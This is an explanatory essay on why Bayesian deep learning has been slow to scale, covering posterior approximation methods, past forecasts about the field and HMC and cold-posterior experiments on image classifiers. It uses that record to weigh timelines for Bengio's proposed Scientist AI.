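# Why Bayesian deep learning has lagged, and what that implies for Scientist AI timelines

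## Bayesian learning, ordinary training and the question about Scientist AI

Bayesian deep learning applies Bayesian statistics to neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and ordinary training searches for a single setting of the weights that fits the data well, known as a point estimate. A Bayesian instead starts with a probability distribution over possible settings, the prior, and updates it with the data to get the posterior. The Bayesian then predicts by averaging over the posterior, which covers all the settings that the data leave plausible. The physicist David MacKay applied this idea to neural networks in 1992. *Position*, a 2024 paper by Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues, 25 researchers in all, argued for the approach but still described its mainstream adoption as "sluggish" and named scalability as the main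 obstacle.

That record matters for Scientist AI, a design by the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators for a system that explains data and answers questions with probabilities but does not pursue goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) want those probabilities to approximate a Bayesian posterior for safety reasons. Suppose two theories explain the evidence equally well, and only one implies that a certain action would do harm. A system that has settled on the other theory reports no danger, while a system that averages over both reports a probability of harm near one half, which is enough to block the action. The design helps only if such a system can compete with ordinary AI, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how to scale the inference methods it relies on. Whether Scientist AI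 faces another thirty-year wait depends on what held the earlier methods back and whether it has the same problem.

### Three heads in a row

Suppose a coin has an unknown probability θ of landing heads, and it lands heads on each of its first three tosses. The probability of that result given θ is θ³. This probability, as a function of θ, is called the likelihood, and it is largest at θ = 1. Maximum likelihood, the principle behind most neural network training, therefore gives the estimate θ = 1, which predicts heads on the fourth toss with certainty.

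A Bayesian needs a prior. A uniform prior treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Multiplying it by θ³, and rescaling so that the total probability is 1, gives the posterior density 4θ³. The prediction for the next toss is the average of θ over that posterior:

∫₀¹ θ · 4θ³ dθ = 4/5

This posterior still peaks at θ = 1, so adding a uniform prior and then picking the most probable value would have changed nothing. Averaging changes the answer because many values below 1 also explain three heads fairly well. The answer also depends on the prior. Someone who has handled a lot of ordinary coins, and whose prior is a bell-like curve around one half (a Beta(10, 10) distribution), ends up at 13/23, or about 0.57.

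After 300 heads in 300 tosses, the uniform prior gives a probability of 301/302 for heads on the next toss. The doubt that shrank between 3 tosses and 300 is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge. Even someone who knew that θ was exactly 0.8 could not be sure of the next toss, and no amount of data would help. This remaining uncertainty is usually called aleatoric uncertainty.

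The arithmetic is easy because a beta prior updated on coin tosses gives a beta posterior, a shortcut that neural networks don't have. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) lists beta distributions and coin tosses among the classic "conjugate" pairs.

### Bayes' rule for a neural network

Replace θ with the weights w of a network, and the tosses with a dataset D. Bayes' rule is then

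p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

Here p(w) is the prior, p(D | w) is the likelihood of the data under a network with weights w, and p(w | D) is the posterior. For a new input x, the posterior predictive distribution over the output y is

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

In words: take the prediction of every possible network, and weight it by how plausible that network is in light of the data.

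Ordinary training already does part of what Bayesian learning requires. Papamarkou and colleagues show in a tutorial appendix that minimizing a standard loss plus a penalty on large weights amounts to finding the peak of p(w | D) under a Gaussian prior. Finding the peak does not require p(D), because dividing by a constant does not move the peak. But p(D) does matter when averaging over the whole posterior, because the probabilities that weight the average have to add up to 1.

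The normalizing term p(D), or evidence, is the integral of p(D | w) p(w) over all possible weights. For the three heads it is ∫θ³ dθ = 1/4. For a network, the integral has as many dimensions as there are weights, and the nonlinear layers rule out a closed formula. Brute force is infeasible even with only a thousand weights, because a grid of ten values per weight has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ points and each point requires a pass over the dataset. Much simpler models have the same problem. In *Variational Inference*, Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016) consider sorting n numbers into K bell-shaped clusters, where the exact evidence is a sum over Kⁿ possible assignments. Three clusters and a hundred numbers already give about 5 × 10⁴⁷ terms. In *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*, Antorán Cabiscol (2024) explains more simply that Bayesian inference scores hypotheses by how well they agree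 with the data, and a modern network has too many hypotheses to score.

Even storing a rough posterior is hard. The obvious approximation is a Gaussian, which needs a mean for each weight and a covariance matrix recording how each pair of weights varies together. At 4 bytes each, one billion weights take up 4 gigabytes. Their covariance matrix has 10¹⁸ entries and takes up about 4 exabytes, enough to fill a million 4-terabyte drives, or half that many if we store only half of the symmetric matrix. A diagonal covariance keeps only each weight's own variance, which brings the total to just 8 gigabytes. But it treats the weights as independent, while in a real network one weight can often grow as another shrinks to compensate, with little change in the output.

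Researchers have therefore looked for something in between. *Laplace Redux* (2021) describes a version that stores compact factors of the matrix for each layer, and another that applies Bayesian inference only to the last layer. In 2024, Antorán Cabiscol avoided storing the matrix by drawing samples instead. He applied the method to ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25 million weights, at a time when language models with billions of weights were routine. To his knowledge, this was the first Bayesian inference at that scale that didn't assume some independence between weights.

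### Four ways to approximate a posterior

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) replaces the integral with an average over samples. The algorithm takes a guided random walk through the space of weights, designed so that in the long run it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. A common step is

w_new = w − α∇U(w) + √(2α) ξ

where U(w) = −log p(D | w) − log p(w), α is a small step size and ξ is random Gaussian noise. Without the noise, this is gradient descent on the training loss. The unknown p(D) drops out because it does not depend on w. This particular step has a small bias that shrinks with α, and other versions remove it by rejecting some moves. Blei and colleagues recommend MCMC where precision is worth a heavy computing bill, for instance on a small dataset that took twenty years to collect. For a network, every sample is a complete copy of the weights, and the walk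 may have to be very long.

Variational inference turns the problem into optimization. It starts from a family of simple distributions q(w), such as Gaussians with diagonal covariance, and looks for the member closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q ‖ p), which is the average of log q − log p over draws from q. It is zero only when the two distributions match. Computing it directly would again require p(D), but an identity gets around this:

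log p(D) = ELBO(q) + KL(q ‖ posterior)

ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

The left side of the first line is constant, so raising the evidence lower bound (ELBO) lowers the divergence by the same amount. A computer can estimate both terms of the ELBO, which measure how well networks drawn from q fit the data and how far q is from the prior.

KL divergence is not symmetric, so the best fit depends on which direction is used. Suppose a single bell curve, q, is fitted to a target, p, that has two equal peaks, at −3 and +3, each with variance 1. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) analyzes this kind of case. The forward divergence, KL(p ‖ q), averages over the target, so it heavily penalizes q for missing any region where the target has probability. Its best fit is a broad curve centered at 0 with variance 10, which covers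 both peaks and the low-probability region between them. The reverse divergence, KL(q ‖ p), averages over q, so the regions q leaves out barely affect it. A narrow curve on one peak scores about 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) and the broad curve roughly 0.94. Lower is better, so the reverse divergence favors the narrow curve even though it misses half the probability. Standard variational inference uses the reverse direction because it needs only the prior and the likelihood, whereas the forward direction normally needs samples from the intractable posterior. Blei and colleagues note that, as a result, variational inference generally understates how spread out the posterior is.

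The Laplace approximation is older than either, going back to a method Pierre-Simon Laplace published in 1774. It takes a trained network, measures how sharply the loss curves upward around the final weights, and places a Gaussian there, narrow where the loss is steep and wide where it is flat. If a coin lands heads eight times in ten tosses and the prior is uniform, the method gives a Gaussian centered at 0.8 with standard deviation 0.126. The true posterior has mean 0.75 and standard deviation 0.120, so the spread is about right, but the center is too high and about 6 percent of the Gaussian's probability lies on impossible values above 1. For networks, Papamarkou and colleagues estimate that the method adds about as much computation as a few more passes through the training data. The Gaussian describes only the posterior peak that training happened to find.

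Amortized inference trains one network to map datasets to posteriors, so each new dataset needs only a single forward pass, whereas all the methods so far start over with each one. For the coin, one would draw a random θ from the prior, simulate some tosses, and train the network to assign high probability to the true θ given those tosses, repeating this many thousands of times. Given three heads, the trained network should output something close to 4θ³. Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025) show in *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* that this procedure minimizes the forward divergence without sampling from a posterior, because each simulated dataset comes with the θ that produced it. It has to train on simulated data, though, while the reverse divergence also allows training on real data whose source is unknown. In their experiments the reverse version generally predicted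 better, even though it tends to miss peaks. One plausible reason is that the forward version can stretch a broad curve over two good explanations, which puts much of its weight on bad ones in between.

### Scoring a probabilistic prediction

Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these methods, because a classifier that is 51 percent sure of a right answer scores the same as one that is 99 percent sure. The log predictive density takes confidence into account. It is the average, over examples held back from training, of the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what actually happened, so higher is better. If the fourth toss is heads, the maximum likelihood forecast scores log 1 = 0 and the Bayesian forecast scores slightly worse, at log 0.8 = −0.22. If it is tails, the Bayesian forecast scores log 0.2 = −1.61 and the maximum likelihood forecast scores minus infinity.

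A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80 percent of the events it puts at 80 percent happen. A calibrated model can still be nearly useless, like a weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning, so researchers usually report calibration alongside another score. Arbel and colleagues list miscalibration among the main weaknesses of ordinary networks and present Bayesian methods as the remedy, but this holds only if the prior and the model are right. If a mint made coins with θ, the probability of heads, spread evenly between 0 and 1, then among the coins that began with three heads, 80 percent of the next tosses would be heads, matching the Bayesian forecast from a uniform prior. If the mint made only fair coins, the forecast would still be 80 percent, but only half of those tosses would be heads. Better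 computation does not fix this kind of mismatch, which is called misspecification.

### A posterior over what?

Bayesian methods can target posteriors over quite different unknowns, and most work in Bayesian deep learning has aimed at a posterior over network weights. Individual weights have no meaning of their own, so nobody has real prior beliefs about them. Many weight settings also compute the same function. For example, renumbering the 100 hidden units of a layer gives 100 factorial equivalent settings, so the posterior has a vast number of identical peaks. *Position* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026) argues that sampling is ready to become the standard method, but acknowledges that its current uses typically involve only millions of parameters.

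Scientists more often want a posterior over the parameters of a simulator, such as how infectious a virus is in a model of an epidemic. There may be only a handful of unknown parameters, each with a clear meaning and a defensible prior. The simulator can also generate as many training examples with known parameter values as the available compute allows, and amortized inference needs such examples. The inference network's own weights can be a point estimate, trained in the ordinary way.

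Scientist AI is meant to estimate a posterior over statements about the world. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which each unknown is a true-or-false variable named by a sentence, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". The prior ranges over causal models of the world and favors those with short descriptions. A neural network, the Predictor, learns to estimate the posterior probability that one statement is true given others. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if its answers are calibrated and do not depend on the effects they would have. An honest Predictor can still be wrong if the data are thin or the prior is bad.

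The Predictor is one network with one set of weights. The 2025 proposal contrasts past work, which tried to represent a distribution over networks, with Scientist AI, which would use a network to represent a distribution over explanations. Scientist AI therefore does not need the 4-exabyte matrix, and the slow progress on weight posteriors is only indirect evidence against it. Its method is closer to the work on simulators, but it lacks the main advantage of that work, because nobody has a simulator of the world that reveals whether a politician was lying or a new drug will work. The Predictor has to infer such things largely from text in which people make claims about them, using a prior over causal models that is far harder to write down than a plausible range for an infection rate.

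## Forecasts that Bayesian methods would become central to AI, and how they turned out

Any estimate of when Scientist AI could compete with ordinary AI has to rely partly on the judgment of researchers who work on Bayesian methods, and those researchers have made predictions before. A prediction can be scored only if it makes a claim that could turn out false and gives a date by which to check it. Much of what advocates have written does neither. The first predictions that can be scored date from 2013, although most histories of the field begin with the work of MacKay and the statistician Radford Neal in the 1990s. That earlier work is better judged by its methods and theorems than as a forecast.

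### DARPA's bet on probabilistic programming

In March 2013, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, launched a 46-month program on probabilistic programming, due to end in 2017 (DARPA 2013). Kathleen Fisher, the program manager, wanted to do for machine learning what high-level programming languages had done for software fifty years earlier. She wanted experts in other fields to be able to build useful applications without also being experts in machine learning.

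A probabilistic program is a simulator that makes random choices. For the coin that landed heads three times, the program would draw θ at random between 0 and 1 and then toss a simulated coin three times. The user writes only this program and supplies the real tosses, and a general-purpose inference engine works out which values of θ could have produced them. The crudest engine runs the program repeatedly and keeps the runs that match the data. One run in four gives three heads, and the values of θ in those runs follow the posterior 4θ³, so the user doesn't need calculus to find it.

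Keeping only the runs that reproduce the data becomes impractical as the data grow. For a particular sequence of 300 tosses, half of them heads, only about one run in 3 × 10⁹¹ matches. Practical engines use far more efficient methods. But because a user can write almost any program, the engine can't rely on shortcuts a statistician would see, such as considering only the number of heads. *Probabilistic machine learning and artificial intelligence* (Ghahramani, 2015) describes the resulting trade-off, in which languages such as Stan restrict the models a user can write but can make inference much faster.

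Stanford had one of the DARPA contracts, which ran from November 2013 to August 2018. Its final report, *Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (Goodman, 2019), describes how the team moved steadily away from general-purpose sampling. They made MCMC steps 20 to 100 times faster on several common models, but sampling still did not scale to large amounts of data. They then tried variational inference, which also scaled less well than they wanted because it handles each data point separately, so they turned to amortized inference. Their language WebPPL caught on for cognitive modeling and Bayesian data analysis, but it ran in JavaScript, which was poor at the array arithmetic that the newer methods needed. They therefore worked with Uber on a successor, Pyro, built on the deep learning library PyTorch. By the time of the report, Pyro had almost 5,000 stars on GitHub and nearly a dozen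 outside contributors.

DARPA's web page for *Probabilistic Programming for Advancing Machine Learning* listed five objectives: shorter model code, faster and cheaper development, models with richer domain knowledge, less need for expertise, and models that span different domains and tools. The new probabilistic programming languages achieved a good part of this for people who already wanted a Bayesian model. The larger promise was that non-experts could build machine learning applications. They now can, but they mostly do it by calling large pretrained networks, and few of them have ever seen a probabilistic program. Goodman concluded that probabilistic programming "holds the promise of revolutionizing computational systems", which is close to DARPA's original hope.

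### Ghahramani's decade

In his May 2015 *Nature* article, Ghahramani also wrote that the coming decade "promises substantial advances" in AI based on the probabilistic framework, and he picked out five areas of research. That decade ended in May 2025. "Substantial advances" is too vague to score, but the five areas are more specific.

| Area | What Ghahramani expected in 2015 | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
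| Probabilistic programming | Could prove revolutionary for machine intelligence and scientific modeling | Established in statistics and cognitive science, marginal in mainstream AI |
| Bayesian optimization | Wide use wherever trying out an option is expensive | Largely correct |
| Data compression | Advances would come from better probabilistic models | Correct in a broad sense, but the best predictors of text are now language models with point-estimate weights |
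| Automatic discovery of models | Software that finds a statistical model and explains it in plain English; a prototype wrote reports of 5 to 15 pages | People now get this mostly from language models |
| Hierarchical models for personalization | Necessary because a big dataset is often many small ones, such as a few records per patient | Still a standard statistical tool; Papamarkou and colleagues were still listing personalized data as an opportunity for Bayesian deep learning in 2024 |

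The problems Ghahramani left out matter more than any of these rows. He acknowledged that deep networks were doing well at recognizing speech, classifying images and predicting words in text without representing uncertainty about their weights. He set such problems aside because they come with a lot of data, and concentrated on those where uncertainty is a key ingredient. That was a sensible division of the field in 2015, but predicting words in text became the basis of modern language models, so the center of AI moved to a problem he had excluded.

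He also wrote that modern inference methods could already handle millions of data points, and that this made probabilistic methods computationally competitive with traditional ones. This was true of many models, because an algorithm can work through a large dataset in small batches. But batching doesn't reduce the number of weights, and Papamarkou and colleagues were mostly talking about large networks when they named scalability as the main obstacle nine years later.

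### What the optimists got right

Bayesian optimization is the clearest success. It searches for the best input to an unknown function when each evaluation takes a lot of time or money, such as finding the most effective of many possible drugs when each test takes weeks. The algorithm fits a probability distribution over functions to the results so far and uses it to choose the next test. A common rule is to pick the option with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which it would beat the current best, counting any shortfall as zero.

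Suppose the best compound so far scores 10. The model predicts a score of 10 for compound A, with a standard deviation of 1, and a score of 9 for compound B, with a standard deviation of 4. The algorithm tests B, because B's expected improvement is about 1.1 and A's is about 0.4. Someone with only the point predictions would test A, so the uncertainty directly changes the decision, and computing it costs almost nothing compared with a laboratory test. Ghahramani could already cite the method's use in tuning the training of deep networks, and DeepMind used it to tune AlphaGo before the 2016 match against Lee Sedol.

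The distribution over functions is usually a Gaussian process, for which exact updating needs only linear algebra if the noise is also Gaussian. Neal showed in the 1990s that a neural network with infinitely many hidden units is, under fairly general conditions, equivalent to a Gaussian process. Papamarkou and colleagues report that Gaussian processes remain the preferred Bayesian method for scientific discovery. They list this as a challenge for Bayesian deep learning, since it means that scientists who want Bayesian answers often don't use neural networks. The computation needed for an exact update grows with the cube of the number of data points, so it is practical for a chemist with 500 experiments but not for a company with a billion web pages.

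Probabilistic generative models have reached far more people. A variational autoencoder, one of the model types that Goodman's team worked on, models each image as the product of a few hidden variables, which it estimates by amortized variational inference. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, learn to turn random noise into a picture step by step. Language models output a probability for every possible next word. All of these models use probabilities for the data or the hidden variables behind them, but normally have only a point estimate of the weights. Ghahramani's forecast therefore looks good if "the probabilistic framework" includes any model that outputs a distribution, but poor if it requires averaging over possible weights.

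### Advocacy, and forecasts that are hard to fail

*The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wilson, 2019) is the best-known argument for the approach from this period, but it is mostly not a forecast. Wilson wrote that recent methods were already more accurate and better calibrated than standard training "while retaining scalability", and he urged colleagues not to discourage the work for being imperfect.

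Averaging over networks helps when the data leave many different networks plausible, a condition that one can check. If the posterior instead has a single sharp peak, averaging may give almost the same result as a point estimate. Wilson thought that modern networks easily met the condition because they have so many weights relative to their data. It is less clear whether the largest language models do. Laurence Aitchison has since argued that ordinary pretraining is already equivalent to Bayesian averaging as long as the model sees each example only once. If he is right, an explicitly Bayesian method has the least to add in the biggest training runs.

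Vincent Fortuin, who leads a research group at Helmholtz AI in Munich and co-wrote the 2024 position paper, predicted a shift towards "more Bayesian-inspired AI systems" over the next decade, which means by 2034. He also expected Bayesian principles to become a key differentiator between companies. He made these predictions in *Building Reliable AI*, a Helmholtz Munich interview from before the paper's presentation that summer. Read loosely, "Bayesian-inspired" might include any chatbot that reports its confidence, so the forecast could come true even if no system computes a posterior.

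Yingzhen Li of Imperial College London made a more specific prediction later in 2024: practitioners' belief that Bayesian networks always need more computing resources than ordinary ones would stop being true "in the near future". A benchmark could refute that prediction, though she gave no year.

### The self-assessments of 2024

The most useful statements in the record are researchers' admissions that their own methods have fallen short. People who have built careers on a method may oversell its prospects, but they have little reason to exaggerate its failures.

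Papamarkou and colleagues found that adoption of Bayesian deep learning had been slow in both research and applications. The best approximate methods could handle networks with millions of weights, while leading models had billions, and only a few papers had tried Bayesian approaches to language models. It was still unclear whether any scalable method could beat a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starts. The standard image benchmarks reward accuracy, where non-Bayesian methods usually have the advantage, and the field needed more meaningful applications to show that its ideas went beyond proof of concept.

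They also set their field the demanding condition that estimating uncertainty should take no more computing power than training a point estimate. Otherwise, a developer might do better to use the extra computing power to train a more accurate ordinary model. This explains much of the field's history. When more computing power reliably produced better models, a Bayesian method that needed ten times as much had to compete with an ordinary model trained with ten times the computing power, not just one of the same size.

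Ordinary AI still had not solved the problem. In January 2024 the authors gave two chatbots the chemical formula of sulfuric acid and asked whether its name was osmium tetroxide. Bing Chat, which used GPT-4, answered yes with 100 percent confidence, and Llama 2 did so with 90 percent. This was good evidence of a need, but the authors had much less evidence that Bayesian methods could meet it in models of that size. They still concluded that there was "a clear path forward".

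In November of that year, nearly 40 researchers, including 13 who had co-written the position paper, attended a week-long seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science center in Germany. The organizers, Fortuin, Khan and colleagues, were blunter in their report, *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI*, writing that Bayesian deep learning methods often "underdeliver in terms of real-world impact". One of the four organizers was Ghahramani, who by then worked at Google DeepMind.

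The organizers blamed the difficulty of computing posteriors, a shortage of flexible priors and a lack of suitable benchmarks. They also said that researchers had expected more than Bayesian methods could give, had overlooked simpler tools, and had then lost faith. One of those simpler tools is conformal prediction, which uses held-back examples to turn any model's outputs into ranges that contain the right answer a chosen share of the time. Participants thought the benefit hardest to get from other methods was updating a model on new data without retraining it from scratch. Thang Bui of the Australian National University gave a talk based on questions that Yee Whye Teh had asked about deep learning in a 2017 lecture. Seven years later, Bui asked the same questions about foundation models (large pretrained models such as GPT-4).

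The participants debated the motion "Bayes is useless if we cannot scale to LLMs" (large language models). Supporters said that language models had become so prominent that Bayesian methods had to scale to them to stay relevant. The methods were essential where data were scarce but struggled with large models. Opponents replied that small datasets, such as those from scientific experiments and clinical trials, are an important use in their own right, and that Bayesian statistics is also a theory of decision-making. They added that the two technologies could work together, with a language model supplying the prior or a diffusion model doing the inference.

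The use of Bayesian methods in clinical trials is enough to refute the claim that they are useless. But opponents of that claim defended the methods largely by pointing to problems outside large-scale AI, so their examples don't support the forecast that Bayesian methods would become central to AI. The suggestion to use language models as priors is more ambitious, but in 2024 it was a research idea.

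Another motion held that Bayes' theorem "is broken for making predictions with large models". Supporters argued that the theorem is for beliefs about real things, not about network weights. They also said that exact inference is often infeasible, priors are frequently wrong, and point estimates or conformal prediction are often more worthwhile. Opponents blamed the implementations rather than the theorem, which applies to models of any size. They said approximate answers can be useful, especially when updating a large pretrained model on a small dataset, but granted that the benefits may shrink as datasets grow. The debate ended without consensus.

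Scientist AI assigns probabilities to statements rather than weights, so the objection about weights matters less for it. But infeasible inference and wrong priors would hurt it as much as they would any other Bayesian system.

### Another turning point

Fortuin (2025), in *Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*, a commentary on the position paper published that July, explained why the position paper was written. He and his colleagues had noticed that fewer junior researchers were coming to the field's annual symposium, and that many of their students seemed unaware of the problems with current machine learning practice. The paper was therefore partly an attempt to recruit researchers, which is a reason to trust its admissions more than its optimistic claims.

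People often complain that Bayesian deep learning doesn't work in practice, and Fortuin conceded that this had been true "until only very recently". He then described several breakthroughs. Researchers could now approximate posteriors over millions of weights with only slightly more computation than ordinary training. They could also specify priors over functions, which is more intuitive than doing so over weights, and use Bayesian methods to choose between models. In work on intensive care patients, he and his collaborators had obtained better predictions and uncertainty estimates, and recommendations that doctors found easier to interpret. The tools were still harder to use than ordinary deep learning, because users had to choose a prior and an inference algorithm, then find an implementation that worked with their network.

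He illustrated the case for uncertainty with a commuter who has 30 minutes to get to work. The true driving times are 32 minutes through the city, 25 by highway and 35 through the forest. For the same routes, tool A predicts 35, 25 and 43 minutes, and tool B predicts 28, 32 and 35. Tool B has the lower mean squared error (21.7 against 24.3), but a commuter who relies on it will drive through the city and arrive late. A third tool gives ranges of 17 to 33 minutes for the city and 25 to 29 for the highway, which makes the highway an easy choice because its whole range is under 30 minutes.

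The example is a good argument against judging models only by average accuracy, but a weaker one for Bayesian methods, since any method that produced those ranges would have helped just as much. Fortuin answers that conformal prediction guarantees its ranges only on average over all routes, whereas the commuter needs them to be right for the fast ones. That is a real limitation, but Bayesian ranges are reliable for a particular route only if the prior and the model are good enough there.

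If the complaint was true until recently, then Wilson's 2019 claim that the methods kept their scalability was premature, at least as a description of what practitioners could use. Sommer and Rügamer made a similar announcement in 2026, writing that sampling had reached computational parity with optimization-based methods and was "at the verge of superseding" them, while calling the promise of principled uncertainty estimates "unfulfilled". Their claim is mainly about which approximation should win within Bayesian deep learning, and sampling could replace variational inference there without replacing any ordinary training.

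A follow-up workshop to the Dagstuhl seminar took place between those two statements, in October 2025. *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI*, the event page from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, repeated that Bayesian deep learning often has less real-world impact than expected. Fortuin, one of the workshop's organizers, may have been right both times, because a method can start to work in experiments years before anyone depends on it.

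Under Bayes' rule, the weight a new announcement deserves depends on how much likelier it is if a turning point has arrived than if it has not. Ghahramani called probabilistic methods computationally competitive in 2015 and Wilson called them scalable in 2019, but broad adoption followed neither statement, so such statements evidently appear whether or not a turning point has arrived. Suppose, for illustration, that one would appear with probability 90 percent at a real turning point and 60 percent otherwise. A reader who had put the chance of a turning point at 20 percent should then raise it only to about 27 percent.

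The same discount should apply to optimistic timelines for Scientist AI from its own advocates, but it doesn't justify confident pessimism. Only DARPA's program and Ghahramani's forecast for the decade had deadlines that have passed, and Ghahramani was right about Bayesian optimization. Experiments can change the estimate much more than announcements can, and Sommer and Rügamer cite some on networks with up to tens of millions of weights.

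## Sampling the posterior of an image classifier: what it cost and what it showed

Advocates of Bayesian deep learning usually assume that a network's exact posterior would predict well if someone could compute it. Two groups that included Google researchers tested this in 2020 and 2021 by sampling the posterior of an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. They reached opposite conclusions. The experiment that took more computation used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which many researchers treat as the gold standard for this kind of problem.

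### How Hamiltonian Monte Carlo works

The basic MCMC step, gradient descent plus noise, moves the weights only slightly, so reaching a much different network takes many steps. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) moves the weights farther by giving them momentum. It treats them as the position of a ball rolling without friction over a landscape. The height of the landscape is the training loss U(w), and its valleys are the regions of high posterior probability.

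To produce one sample, HMC first gives the ball a random push. The push is a momentum m with one entry per weight, drawn from a standard Gaussian. HMC then simulates the ball's path in many short "leapfrog" steps of size Δ:

m ← m − (Δ/2) ∇U(w)

w ← w + Δ m

m ← m − (Δ/2) ∇U(w)

Finally, HMC accepts or rejects the new weights. A real ball would keep its total energy, H = U(w) + ½‖m‖², constant, but the simulated energy drifts because the steps are finite. HMC accepts the new weights with probability min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)). Otherwise it keeps the old weights and counts them as another sample. This rule ensures that the samples follow the exact posterior in the long run, despite the simulation's errors.

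For a single weight whose posterior is a standard Gaussian, U(w) = w²/2. If the weight starts at w = 1 with no momentum, one step of size 0.5 moves it to 0.875 and lowers the energy from 0.500 to 0.493, so HMC accepts. One step of size 3 from the same start moves it to −3.5 and raises the energy to about 13, so HMC almost certainly rejects.

Each leapfrog step requires ∇U(w), which is a sum over every training example. Ordinary training estimates this sum from a small random batch, and the errors largely average out. In HMC, these errors would accumulate over thousands of steps as spurious energy, and the acceptance test would reject nearly every proposal. The test also requires the likelihood of the full dataset. With 40,960 images and batches of 80, one exact gradient takes as much computation as 512 steps of ordinary training.

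Stochastic-gradient MCMC estimates the gradient from small batches of data and drops the acceptance test. Its simplest form, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), is the basic MCMC step with this estimated gradient, and other versions add momentum and friction. This saves computation but introduces two errors. Noise from the batches tends to spread the samples too widely, and nothing removes the bias from taking finite steps. Smaller steps reduce both errors but make the sampler explore more slowly. Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*, explain that random batches make the bias proportional to the step size instead of its square, so halving the step only halves the bias. Their sampler makes the bias proportional to the square again by going through the batches in order and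 then in reverse. Their proof assumes a landscape with a single smooth valley, which neural networks don't have.

### Sixty million passes through the data

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran full-batch Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier. They spread 40,960 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images over 512 Google TPU chips.

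The length of the ball's path largely determined how much computation each sample took. If the posterior were a round Gaussian with standard deviation α, a path of length πα/2 would end at a point that depends only on the random push, so each sample would be independent of the last. Izmailov and colleagues set α to the prior's standard deviation, √(1/5), which gives a length of about 0.70. They needed steps of 0.00001 to keep the energy error small, so each sample took 70,248 steps. Each step required a pass through all the images, and one sample took about an hour. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240, for a total of 720 networks.

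The whole run took over 60 million passes through the data, about 120,000 times the 500 they used to train one ordinary network. They ran HMC to study the posterior and called it impractical for most real uses.

| Method | Passes through the data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on corrupted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 500 | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Variational inference, diagonal Gaussian | 800 | 86.5% | 75.4% |
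| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 25,000 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| SGLD | 10,000 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| HMC, one chain | about 20 million | 89.6% | 70.9% |

On clean images, HMC, the best available approximation to the exact posterior, was six percentage points more accurate than ordinary training and one point more accurate than a large ensemble. It also had the best log predictive density on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a collection of film reviews. This is good evidence that averaging over a posterior can improve predictions. But SGLD came within 0.3 points of HMC's accuracy with about one two-thousandth of the passes, so very little of the benefit depended on getting the posterior exactly right.

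Even this run may not have reached the exact posterior. About 91 percent of the predicted probabilities passed a standard test of agreement between chains, but some individual weights failed it badly, which means the chains were sampling different regions of weight space.

The last column of the table shows average accuracy on test images corrupted in 16 ways, including blurring and added noise. These results are much worse for the Bayesian case. HMC was no more accurate than a single ordinary network and about eight percentage points less accurate than SGLD, a cruder approximation of the same posterior. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits with heavy added noise, an ordinary network got about 60 percent right and a single HMC sample got about 20 percent.

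Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022) report in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* that follow-up work traced this weakness to the standard priors. Suppose, for example, that a corner pixel is black in every training image. The data then carry no information about the weights attached to that pixel, so their posterior is as wide as their prior. When noise brightens the pixel, the randomly sampled weights disturb the prediction. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights avoids this by shrinking those weights towards zero. The follow-up work proposed priors that depend on the inputs, and these helped.

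People usually want uncertainty estimates for these unfamiliar cases, and Scientist AI's safety argument depends on those estimates. The HMC result shows that a more accurate posterior can make predictions worse in such cases if the prior is poorly chosen for what the training data didn't cover.

### The cold posterior effect

A year earlier, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) had found in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* that the posterior did worse than ordinary training. They also knew of no publicized industrial use of Bayesian neural networks as of early 2020.

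They compared posteriors at different "temperatures" T:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

T = 1 gives the true posterior. A temperature below 1 gives a "cold" posterior, which is narrower, as if each observation had occurred 1/T times. For the coin that landed heads three times, a uniform prior and T = 1/10 give a posterior proportional to θ³⁰ instead of θ³. The forecast of heads on the next toss rises from 4/5 to 31/32 with no new tosses. As T approaches zero, the forecast approaches that of the point estimate, θ = 1.

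Wenzel and colleagues ran a stochastic-gradient sampler on ResNet-20 for 1,500 passes over the training data and averaged the predictions of 27 sampled networks. At temperature T = 1, the average did worse than a single ordinary network, which got 92.2 percent of test images right. Below about T = 1/10 it improved a great deal, and even at T = 1/10,000 it beat the ordinary network. A text classifier trained on film reviews also did best at low temperatures, between about 0.01 and 0.2.

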